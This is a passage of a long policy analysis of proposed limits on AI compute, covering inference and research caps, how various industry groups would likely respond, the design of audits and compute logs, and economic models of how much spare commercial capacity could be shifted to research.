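The cloud companies' views on an inference cap are harder to establish than the developers' views on pacing. No regulator appears to have asked Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or Nvidia to comment on one. Huang's public remarks concern the speed of AI development, and the Senate hearing where he testified on 3 December 2026 was about export controls. Oracle's and Google's objections to the diffusion rule suggest they would resist a limit on quantity. Microsoft's response suggests it would accept inspections and security standards more readily than such a limit.

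Cloud companies don't always side with chip makers, however. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, which would have restricted its sales while giving Microsoft and Amazon priority over Chinese buyers. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, but Microsoft and Amazon's support shows that large technology companies will back a limit on compute when others bear the cost.

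Under a broad cap, cloud companies would lose business too. Anthropic alone has agreed to buy about $269 billion of computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Minimum payments would protect part of this income at first, so most of the suppliers' losses would come later, when Anthropic signed smaller contracts. Anthropic might therefore complain first, even though the cloud companies and chip makers could lose as much over ten years.

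Nvidia has no such protection for chips it hasn't yet sold. Parekh notes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas limits on models' capabilities would not. Nvidia would probably oppose a research cap as well, but with less reason, because companies could still buy chips to serve customers.

### How the design divides developers

A research cap hurts developers that compete on having the best model, but not equally. If a leading company uses 600,000 H100-equivalents for research and a smaller rival uses 300,000, a cap of 300,000 per company would halve the leader's research compute and leave the rival's unchanged. A rule that made both cut research to the same percentage of their chips would preserve the leader's advantage. The leader should therefore prefer a percentage limit, and the rival should prefer an absolute one.

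Companies would also disagree about what counts as serving customers. If Meta's ranking of posts and advertisements counted, the company could meet a floor on external inference without moving many chips away from research. A company that mainly sells a chatbot or coding agent would not have this advantage and would want a narrower definition.

Almost none of these groups has stated a position on either kind of cap. The table therefore lists what each would probably want, inferred from its business interests and the exemptions in past rules.

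| Group | Under a broad cap | Under a research cap | Exemption it would probably seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Lose orders | Keep most orders unless slower progress reduces demand | Chips for approved uses or trusted buyers |
| Cloud companies | Lose growth, with some protection from contracts | Lose research tenants but can rent to others | Trusted status and existing contracts |
| Leading developers | Sell less, perhaps at higher prices | Lose part of their lead | Safety research and work for government |
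| Rivals with many users | Must ration their users | May catch up | A broad definition of customer use |
| Small developers | May be unable to expand | Affected mainly by paperwork | A minimum size |
| Business customers | Pay more or get less | May get more service now and better models later | Health care and other essential services |

Leading developers have a reason to dislike a research cap even if it costs them no revenue today. They charge more for the best model, and a company that expects to have it next year stands to lose those sales. AI Futures Project designed its proposals so that companies could keep earning money from existing models. This should soften their opposition but can't remove it, because a company that relies on being ahead doesn't want its rivals to have time to catch up.

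A broad cap could appeal to an established company if it received its permits free. In the earlier example of a 30% cut, sellers gained $30 for each $100 that customers had been spending. A new company would have to buy permits from its competitors or do without. An established company could therefore oppose a cap publicly and still lobby hard for a generous share of the permits once a cap looks likely.

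The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, shows how this can happen. Governments at first gave away nearly all the permits, mostly in line with past emissions. Power companies could sell the permits they got for free, so they treated a permit's market price as a cost of burning coal and charged more for electricity. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that generators in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of that cost. Since 2013 most generators have had to buy their permits at auction. Steel, cement and other industries that compete with foreign producers kept many free permits, because the EU feared they would otherwise move production abroad. AI companies could make the same argument about foreign models. But they might find it harder than power companies to raise prices, because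 users can switch to a foreign chatbot more easily than to foreign electricity.

### Self-interest or fair warning

On the simplest reading, companies oppose limits on whatever they sell. Nvidia fought restrictions on chip exports, Meta wants to keep developing AI while it tries to catch up, and Anthropic favoured export quotas that didn't apply to it. At Huang's hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Sceptics also doubt companies that call for restraint. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

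Companies that sell compute may be right about the harm a cap would do, even if they have a motive to exaggerate it. They know better than regulators which contracts a cap would break and which customers would leave, and economic estimates suggest that a lasting broad cap could be very expensive. Whatever Microsoft stood to gain, its complaint that the diffusion rule treated Switzerland and Poland as less trustworthy than other European countries was also fair. Regulators should consider these warnings, and can check many of them by asking for contracts, customer numbers and data on chip use. They should discount any figure that comes without a clear method, such as Oracle's 80%.

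Positions that go against a company's interests are more informative. OpenAI's pause in training seems to have been one, though its length is unknown and OpenAI chose when to start it. Amodei has also rejected protections that companies often want from regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law. Neither example is much evidence about inference caps, but they do make it harder to dismiss everything these companies say about safety as marketing.

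The argument that no company can slow down alone is the hardest to judge, because it is convenient for companies and probably true. A company that cut its research by half while its rivals carried on would lose ground and might not slow the industry much. But it could still support a binding rule for everyone, draft one, or disclose how it divides its compute. If it refuses to do any of these, competition is a poor excuse. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives it more legal room than most companies have to accept a binding rule.

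Lobbying over the three past rules probably understates the opposition that a broad cap on inference would meet. Two of the rules targeted foreigners, and their supporters could appeal to national security. The third would have imposed duties on data centres without limiting how much computing power anyone could use. None would have required an American hospital, bank or student to use less AI. Those users had little reason to write to the Commerce Department about chip quotas for India, but they would have good reason to complain about a broad cap.

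The government has interrupted service in one recent case. Fortune reports that in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies complied, and Anthropic's customers later regained access. The restrictions were temporary and concerned what particular models could do, so customers could presumably use other models in the meantime. That would be harder under a cap on every company.

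Politics has changed too. The diffusion rule ended under an administration that wanted fewer limits on AI, and a governor who worried about innovation vetoed SB 1047. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need the president's signature. A research cap might be more likely to pass in Congress than a broad cap, because its supporters could tell customers that it would not affect their service.

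## Proposals that limit research and spare customers

Supporters of a research cap can promise customers that their service is safe only if lawmakers can define an exemption for it and inspectors can check compliance. Several designs for such an exemption appeared in 2026, some with percentages, logging rules and sampling plans. No company appears to operate under any of them yet. The designs give a fairly clear picture of what an exemption would have to contain, but much less evidence of how well it would work if a company tried to get around it.

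### A cap without a carve-out

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent the development of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The second limit caps the rate of inference, with no exception for customers.

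The training limit is about as much computation as training a leading model already takes. The inference limit equals about 100,000 H100s at full theoretical speed, the same threshold that California's SB 1047 used to define a computing cluster. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for customers, which is about 8.5 times the limit. But chips that serve models seldom get near their theoretical speed. If OpenAI's inference chips ran at a tenth of that speed, they performed about 0.85 × 10²⁰ operations a second, just under the limit. In that case, the cap would have required OpenAI to cut back only if a regulator counted the operations its chips could perform rather than the ones they did perform.

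The effect of a cap also depends on whether the regulator counts operations for each running copy of a model or for all copies together. A model with 70 billion weights could write 100 tokens a second for some seven million users at once before it reached 10²⁰ operations a second. A cap on each copy would hardly affect anyone. A cap on all copies together would restrict the most popular chatbots first, while a research department running a few hundred thousand copies of the same model would be far below the limit. Larger models narrow that gap, since one ten times the size would reach the limit at 700,000 users. Still, an inference cap at this level would mostly restrict chatbot users rather than automated research. The training limit probably does more of what Aguirre intends.

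### Floors for customers and for safety research

AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, soon after the employees' open letter on pacing. Its main option on compute would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it makes public. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents, which now uses 600,000 for research, would have at most 50,000 for that work.

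A floor also ties research to sales. If a company uses E chips for customers, a 70% floor lets it use at most

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × E ≈ 0.43E

for everything else. With 400,000 chips working for customers, the hypothetical company could run only about 171,000 others, and some 429,000 would sit idle until it found more demand. To use its whole fleet it would have to sell 75% more inference. With unit-elastic demand, that would push the price down by 43%. The company might accept such a price, or serve more people free, because every 14 extra chips working for customers would entitle it to one more for capabilities research. Customers do well out of this. The auditor's job gets harder, since the company now has a reason to count as much as it can as customer use.

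The safety floor needs a different kind of check. Most research on making models safe also offers insight into how to make them more capable, and a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to separate the two. AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the research. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then be funding work its competitors could use. The floor would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to non-profit organisations.

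Having to publish code may lead a laboratory to test safety methods on something less relevant than its best production code, which it won't want to release. The proposal allows approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and lets researchers ask auditors for more. It still assumes that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. The company would then have the equivalent of 10% for capabilities, twice the nominal amount.

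AI Futures Project suggests raising the customer floor to 100% in an emergency and thinks the government could do this with little preparation. Nobody could then train a frontier model. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that saw the pause coming might generate training data beforehand. The pause would also stop any safety research that needs the company's own chips, unless lawmakers added an exception, which would be hard to police.

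The compute for a safety floor has to come from other uses, and sparing customers isn't always the least harmful way to find it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capabilities research harms them later, because it delays both better models and the release of chips when that research is finished. If those chips could serve customers at once, the delay is harmful enough that, in Gan's baseline, the compute for safety research should come from customer service. If they couldn't, some should come from capabilities research too.

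In that baseline, if customers gave up about two months' worth of service, mostly early on, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. Both percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that taking safety compute from research becomes the better choice once research uses more than about 64% of compute, because a cut of a given size then delays research less. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, the case for taking safety compute from research is strong even by Gan's analysis.

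### Caps on capabilities research

A cap on research can let the company decide how to use the rest of its chips. Larsen and Dean, who also write for AI Futures Project, proposed in November 2026 that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research. In their example, which uses a looser limit of 20%, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for misuse classifiers and for research with little effect on capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%.

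The cap guarantees only the first of those changes. A company could comply by leaving the chips idle or by not buying new ones. Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they think the matter is urgent.

A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company grows. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year and it now uses 66 of its 100 units for capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut research to 15 units at first, but growth would bring it back to 66 after about 16 months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit of either zero or 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. The table applies these rules to the hypothetical company, treating spending and chips as equivalent.

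| Rule | Capabilities research allowed at first | Reserved for customers | Capabilities research allowed after chips double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% customer floor | None | Every chip in use | None |
| 70% customer floor, 25% safety floor | 50,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | 150,000 | Nothing | 300,000 |
| Cap at 10% of end-2026 compute | 100,000 | Nothing | 100,000 |

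Calero's June 2026 proposal has the most parts, though it gives no percentages. It would set a hard annual cap on each company's research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run. Small developers would stay below the level where the tax begins. A company could earn a higher cap by getting approval for its case that it can manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

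As a rough example, suppose the cap is 400,000 H100-equivalents, and the tax starts at 200,000 and rises steadily from zero to 100% of a rental price of $2 an hour at the cap. A company that used its full allowance would owe about $1.75 billion a year, which adds a quarter to the cost of its compute. A company that thought it was close to a breakthrough would probably pay, while one running marginal experiments might cancel some.

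The limit on single training runs stops a company from using its whole annual allowance on one very large run, which the annual cap alone would permit. Final runs take only about 10% of a laboratory's research compute, according to the one estimate Calero relies on. Even if the cap cut research compute by a third, a company that stopped its experiments could therefore make one run nearly seven times as large as before. A very large run is also harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

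The two research caps use different units, and the choice of unit especially affects automated research. Larsen and Dean count chip-hours, converted to a common type of chip. Calero counts operations, including those in failed runs, because he thinks chip-hours and spending are easier to manipulate. But reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, performs perhaps half as many operations per chip-hour as pre-training. A cap on operations would therefore allow about twice as many chip-hours of reinforcement learning as of pre-training. Chip-hours seem the safer unit if the cap is meant to limit a growing workforce of automated researchers.

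### Conditions and waiting periods

IFP proposes no restrictions until there is a reason for them. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer. This plan would burden companies the least for now, and progress could still be much faster than today's. It also leaves the hardest questions for later, including where to set the thresholds and whether incentives would be enough to sway a company that believed it was winning.

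Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit restricts how a company uses a new model, not how much compute the company uses. As quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the proposal would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. AI Futures Project had suggested a similar rule in August, with a wait of about nine months.

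A waiting period would still require an inspector to tell customers' work from the company's research, though it looks like the simplest carve-out because customers could use the new model throughout. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that someone must also check that publicly released models aren't doing AI research that then gets back to the company. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate research caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally have both.

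### From a log entry to an audit

Lifland calls the checking system "verified compute allocation disclosures." A company reports how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor confirms that the compute visible to the auditor follows the reported split and that the company isn't using other compute elsewhere. Counting chips helps with checking for hidden compute, but confirming the split requires a record of what each chip was doing and for whom.

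A company's split of compute can change from hour to hour, so a single inspection would not be enough. Anthropic's prospectus, as Gan quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and internal uses. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies log every job as it runs.

The accountant's contract question and the engineer's research agent are hard to tell apart on a chip, but the proposed log would distinguish them. The accountant's entry would record the customer account, the model, the type of chip, the time, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used in training. The engineer's entry would be listed under internal inference and would link to any AI research jobs the agent had started. The experiment would have its own entry, listing its owner, code, datasets and the agent that launched it. An auditor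 could follow these links from an agent to the work it served.

The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common unit and sort the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also improves safety. They concede that the term is hard to define crisply. Spare machines, chips under repair and racks not yet in use go into a separate idle category.

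Counting all mixed research as capabilities research prevents companies from relabelling capabilities work as safety work, but it also counts genuine safety work against the cap. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn about both problems in laws that apply once a model's development passes a certain cost or amount of compute. They want accounting standards that leave companies few opportunities for gaming and don't discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk.

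Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting split, its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as having little effect on capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that class really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is

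0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

If the misclassified share were only 2%, the chance that a single report's sample included some of it would be about 55%. Over a year of reports, at least one sample would almost certainly include some. Whether anyone recognised it would depend on how candidly it was described.

Larsen and Dean would first place the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with heavier penalties, such as a company's financial statements. They expect the threat of liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers themselves. AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might together be enough to verify a customer floor, though it would prefer auditors with access similar to a trusted employee's.

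None of this requires new hardware, so a government could act sooner. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes that the more ambitious technical methods, meant for treaties between countries that don't trust each other, are not ready to deploy. AI Futures Project believes government-backed auditors inside the companies should be enough for a domestic rule, but wants hardware checks for an international one.

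Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% despite that motive. Nobody seems to have tried this system at a working laboratory, so the estimate deserves less weight than an error rate from a pilot would. It also matters what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of capabilities compute, a company with a 15% cap might really be using about 16%. If it is six percentage points of all compute, the company might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

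### Where customer use shades into research

A customer may itself do AI research. A university group or a rival laboratory might rent a coding agent to test a new training method, and a floor applied only to the seller would count this as serving customers. Calero proposes a rule that applies to the buyer. Compute, or money spent on access to someone else's models, counts as research if a company controls it and the outputs benefit the company's research in some way. A laboratory that bought inference from a competitor would have to count it against its own cap.

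The same rule settles most cases of rented chips. If Anthropic trains a model on chips it rents from Google, the chips count once, against Anthropic, because Anthropic decides how to use them. Small buyers are harder to handle, because a start-up below the threshold could do AI research on purchased inference without anyone counting it. That is reasonable for one start-up, but less so for fifty with the same owner. Calero accepts that regulators would need a way to count related companies together.

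AI Futures Project would have AI companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside, so that training data doesn't come back to them through customers. This rule is simple to write but broad, because many firms that sell training data presumably use AI to draft or check it, and a strict ban would cut AI companies off from them. Calero's test would let a company buy such data and count the compute used to make it toward the research cap, if the seller could say how much that was. Neither rule covers AI-written text and code that customers publish freely and anyone can collect.

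Companies also learn from their customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid them to train on customer data or on anything else they retain from serving customers. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from training a misuse classifier on real attempts at misuse, which lawmakers would surely want to allow. Larsen and Dean instead count training on customer data toward a company's limit, and the 66% total for capabilities in their first example appears to include it. If customers used 51% of a company's compute and the company trained on a tenth of their traffic, that training alone would use about a third of a 15% allowance.

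Counting is better for customers, because the products they use improve when companies learn from their complaints. But it measures the compute that produced an exchange, which may have little to do with how useful the exchange is for training. A few thousand conversations in which expert programmers correct a model's mistakes could matter more than millions of requests for recipes. A regulator who mainly wanted to slow research would have reason to prefer the ban, with a written exception for safety.

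Private traffic limits what any auditor can learn. Some businesses require AI companies to keep no copy of their requests (zero data retention), and a hospital or law firm may have little choice about it. For these customers, Larsen and Dean's log would show the account, the model, the time and the number of tokens, but no transcript. Suppose a company gives customers 51% of its compute, and 40% of that use is private. Auditors would then have no transcripts for about 20% of the company's compute, more than the 15% allowed for capabilities research.

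The gap is less serious than that comparison suggests. A company can't train on requests it has really deleted, which largely removes the problem of customer logs. The auditor can also confirm that the account belongs to a real hospital with a plausible amount of use. A customer could still do AI research in private, and the auditor has to judge that risk by who the customer is. AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with privacy, because an AI auditor can examine sensitive material and then have its memory wiped. If nobody may store the traffic, such an auditor would have to read each request while it was being answered, and customers would have to accept that.

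Some uses inside the company are neither research nor service to customers. Calero would presumably leave the finance department's use of a model to prepare invoices out of the research cap, since it doesn't help research. Work that makes models cheaper to run is harder to classify, because it lowers customers' prices and also lets the company run more research agents on the same chips. It probably counts as capabilities research under Larsen and Dean's definition, so customers would lose some of those lower prices even under a cap written to spare them.

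### Whether limits on compute are too easy to game

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is sceptical of all these proposals. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a company must pass before it goes further, and speed limits on progress itself. Leicht writes that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine all three in sequence. He also says that politicians will turn to blunt measures if nobody prepares a better one, and his examples include an order to put all compute into external inference, which is what AI Futures Project proposes as a stopgap.

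Larsen and Dean, who published a day before Leicht, had already conceded much of his point. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most are compute outside the company's own records and capabilities research filed under another heading. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, as managers under pressure judge borderline cases in the company's favor. Larsen and Dean would have each company state that it does neither, so that a false statement carries legal consequences. Calero adds a rough cross-check, which subtracts reported inference from the company's total compute and compares the remainder with its figure for research. He admits that this fails if the company has labelled research as inference, which is one reason he wants the separate limit on training runs.

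Lifland replies more broadly that the alternatives have the same weakness. Someone has to verify that a company that fails a safety gate has stopped training in every data centre, and that a company under a speed limit is keeping its newest model away from research. This argument is convincing about hidden compute, which would undermine any of the three proposals. It is less convincing about misfiled research, because a safety gate doesn't require anyone to sort a company's compute by purpose as long as the company passes.

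Westover argues that safety gates have their own weakness, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Decisions would rest on contestable judgement, under strong financial pressure to approve, and regulators could favour one company over another without leaving much evidence. A breach of a compute limit is less open to dispute, so corruption is easier to catch. AI Futures Project made a similar comparison in August, when it still considered a well-run limit on risk the best system in principle.

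How much cheating a cap can tolerate depends on how deeply it cuts research and how much research it leaves. Under the worse reading of the 6% error, a company could exceed a 15% limit by six full points. If it had used 66% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap, its share would still fall to 21%, a cut of more than two thirds. AI Futures Project's two floors leave far less room for cheating, because only 5% remains for capabilities and the same six points would more than double that share.

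## Models of commercial capacity as a reserve for research

Even if companies report accurately, a cap could fail because a legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or a company that thinks it is close to a breakthrough ignores it. A company could then switch chips from serving customers to research. Commercial headroom is the compute that a cap allows because it serves customers, and the reserve is the part of that compute that a company could switch to research. No cap has failed in this way, so the evidence about reserves consists of models and arithmetic.

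### One hundred units of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. Customers use 60, research inference uses 20, and training and experiments use the other 20. Total inference is therefore 80, and research compute is 40.

Suppose lawmakers impose a broad cap of 60 units on inference. The company has to cut 20 units of inference and can choose which. It can keep all its research inference and cut the units serving customers to 40. It can also stop serving customers and triple its research inference from 20 units to 60. Either way, the 20 units that can no longer run inference can be used for training.

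If the company protects its research, tightening the cap doesn't reduce research inference until it has ended all service to customers. At a cap of 20, customers get nothing and the research agents run as before. A cap of 10 would halve research inference. A real company needs revenue and wouldn't protect its research so completely, but a broad cap leaves the company to decide how much to protect.

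A 60% floor on external inference lets the company continue operating as it does now. If its fleet doubles to 200 units, it can use up to 80 for research, twice as many as before.

A fixed cap of 10 units on research inference immediately halves it and leaves customer compute unchanged. Research compute falls from 40 units to 30, provided that another rule keeps the 10 displaced units out of training. The 60 customer units are now the reserve. If the cap fails and the company switches all 60 to research, research compute rises from 30 units to 90, or to 100 if the company also uses the displaced units.

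The company already had this reserve before the cap. It could have moved its 60 customer units into research on any day, but didn't because customers were paying for them. But the cap makes research compute scarcer, which raises the value of each extra unit, and the company may keep buying chips while the cap lasts.

### From compute to progress

Tripling research compute doesn't triple progress, because teams duplicate one another's work and the best ideas usually get tested first. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that research output rises with compute to the power two-thirds:

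output ∝ C^(2/3)

where C is research compute. Tripling C multiplies output by about 2.1, so a company that went from 30 units to 90 would roughly double its output. The exponent is an assumption, not a measurement. Gan uses one half in his scenario, and tripling compute then speeds research up by only 73%.

With the two-thirds exponent, the cap in the example also slows research by a smaller percentage than it cuts research compute. Cutting compute from 40 to 30 units reduces output by about 17%, so the company loses roughly two months of progress in a year under the cap. If the cap then failed and the company used 90 units, research would run 72% faster than before the cap, and the company would make up the lost progress in about three months. This assumes that it would otherwise have kept research at 40 units.

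### Agents and experiments

So far the example has treated research compute as one thing. But an agent that proposes an idea and an experiment that tests it are different uses of chips, and a company can run short of one while it has plenty of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a standard economic model of the problem:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

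Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of AI labour and K is the compute available for experiments. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, they substitute poorly, and the pace has a ceiling however many agents the company adds. The ceiling is about six times the starting pace at ρ = −0.4, a value that Epoch AI borrowed from a study of American manufacturing, and about 30 times at ρ = −0.2.

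The ceiling exists because the company can run only so many experiments, however many agents it has. Suppose 100 agents propose changes to the way a model learns, and the company has enough chips to test ten changes a week. With 700 agents, it would have more proposals to choose from, cleaner code and fewer wasted runs, but it could still test only ten changes a week. Once the agents have made the most of those tests, adding more agents achieves very little.

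In the 100-unit example, the capped company uses 10 units to run agents and 20 for training and experiments. The table shows what it could gain from the reserve if ρ is −0.4. Research effort is Y in Forethought's model, and the last column raises it to the power two-thirds to allow for duplicated work.

| Use of the 60 customer units | Units for agents | Units for training and experiments | Research effort | Output |
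|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for agents | 70 | 20 | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| All for training and experiments | 10 | 80 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Split in the existing proportions | 30 | 60 | 3 times | 2.1 times |
| Same split, but customer chips run experiments half as well | 30 | Equivalent to 40 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |

The factor of one half in the last row is a guess at the effect of weaker networking in racks built to serve customers. Experiments that fit on a single rack might lose nothing, while a test close to the size of a frontier training run might be impossible.

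Poor substitution makes the reserve less valuable, but not by much. Putting all 60 units into agents multiplies research effort by 2.2 if ρ is −0.4 and by 2.4 if ρ is −0.2. The ceilings on research effort at these two values are far apart, but the company doesn't get near either, because the reserve multiplies its number of agents by only seven. The value of ρ would matter much more if each chip could run hundreds of times as many agents.

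Forethought argues against the bottleneck. The usual estimates of ρ come from industries where the ratio of workers to machines changed by perhaps a factor of two, and they don't account for workers becoming smarter. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, but Forethought replies that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past decade without software progress slowing down. It thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a very fast software-driven intelligence explosion a 10% to 40% chance despite the bottleneck.

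Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their results were opposite depending on what they assumed research needs. If it needs raw compute, labour and compute substitute easily, and seven times as many agents would raise research effort about 3.5 times in the example. If it needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, labour and experiments are almost perfect complements, and the extra agents would achieve nothing without more experiments.

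Neither answer deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that in every year, every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They warn that this could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

### When a company would give up revenue

A company that moves commercial chips to research loses the income that helps pay for them. Suppose each customer unit in the example brings in $1 billion a year. Before any cap, moving one unit to research raises research compute from 40 to 41 units and research output by about 1.7%, which is equivalent to about six extra days of progress over a year. The company should make that trade if getting its next model a day sooner is worth more than about $165 million.

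Moving all 60 units costs $60 billion and gains about 307 days of progress, or $195 million per day gained. With Gan's exponent of one half, the cost per day is about $220 million for a single unit and $283 million for all 60. If a cap has already cut research compute to 30 units, the trade is slightly more attractive, because the first extra unit produces about 10% more research than it would without the cap.

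Few ordinary product launches are worth $165 million a day, but some people in the industry expect the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's argument that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems will help to make smarter ones. A chief executive who believes this might give up a great deal of revenue for a few months' lead.

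The temptation would also grow as models improve. In Gan's scenario, a given amount of research compute advances capability ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff (his name for the period of rapid AI progress) as at the start. Giving up a billion dollars of sales would therefore yield ten times as much capability near the end, when a regulator would most want the cap to hold.

Company spending on research agents is another way to measure the trade. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, $1 billion buys about 417,000 researcher-days, enough for about 1,670 researchers over a year of 250 working days. A researcher-day here means one human researcher's use of AI for a day, not a day's work by an automated researcher.

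List prices suit this comparison because they are roughly what OpenAI gives up when it runs its own agents instead of selling the same service, as long as it has enough buyers. The compute itself costs less than the list price. If compute costs 18 cents for each dollar of sales, the highest estimate for Anthropic in early 2026, then $1 billion spent on compute would support about 2.3 million researcher-days. Research agents are therefore much cheaper for a company with spare chips than for one that has to turn customers away.

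Researchers' use of AI is also rising quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, and the figure published in November was four times as high. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A company with 2,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI every working day would use $1.2 billion a year. Three more doublings would bring that to $9.6 billion. Research agents could therefore take a noticeable share of the chips that serve customers, even if no one decided to abandon them.

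Progress won't rise in proportion to that spending. In an earlier report on research acceleration, published in September, OpenAI warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that its overall pace probably won't keep up with the growth in agent use.

Giving up revenue also reduces the number of chips a company can buy later. Suppose the company in the example drops all its customers and uses its 100 units for research, but can no longer afford to expand. A rival that keeps its customers doubles its fleet every year and uses 40% of it for research. The rival's research compute starts at 40 units and passes 100 after about 16 months. Dropping customers therefore makes sense only for a short burst of research, unless investors are willing to replace the lost income.

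### Efficiency gains and growing demand

A company may be able to free chips for research without turning customers away. For example, if it uses 60 chips to serve customers and its engineers double the number of requests each chip can handle, 30 chips can do the same work and the other 30 can be used for research.

Growing demand may absorb the capacity that efficiency gains free up. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold in a year, about as fast as the number of tokens per dollar rose in the analysis cited earlier. If customers want ten times as many tokens, serving them still takes all 60 units. If they want only five times as many, 30 units become free, and if they want 20 times as many, serving them takes 120. If demand grew as fast as Epoch AI's indicators suggest, no units would become free.

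Chips freed in this way are the part of the reserve most likely to go to research, because the company loses no sales by using them. A broad cap would even let the company train models on them.

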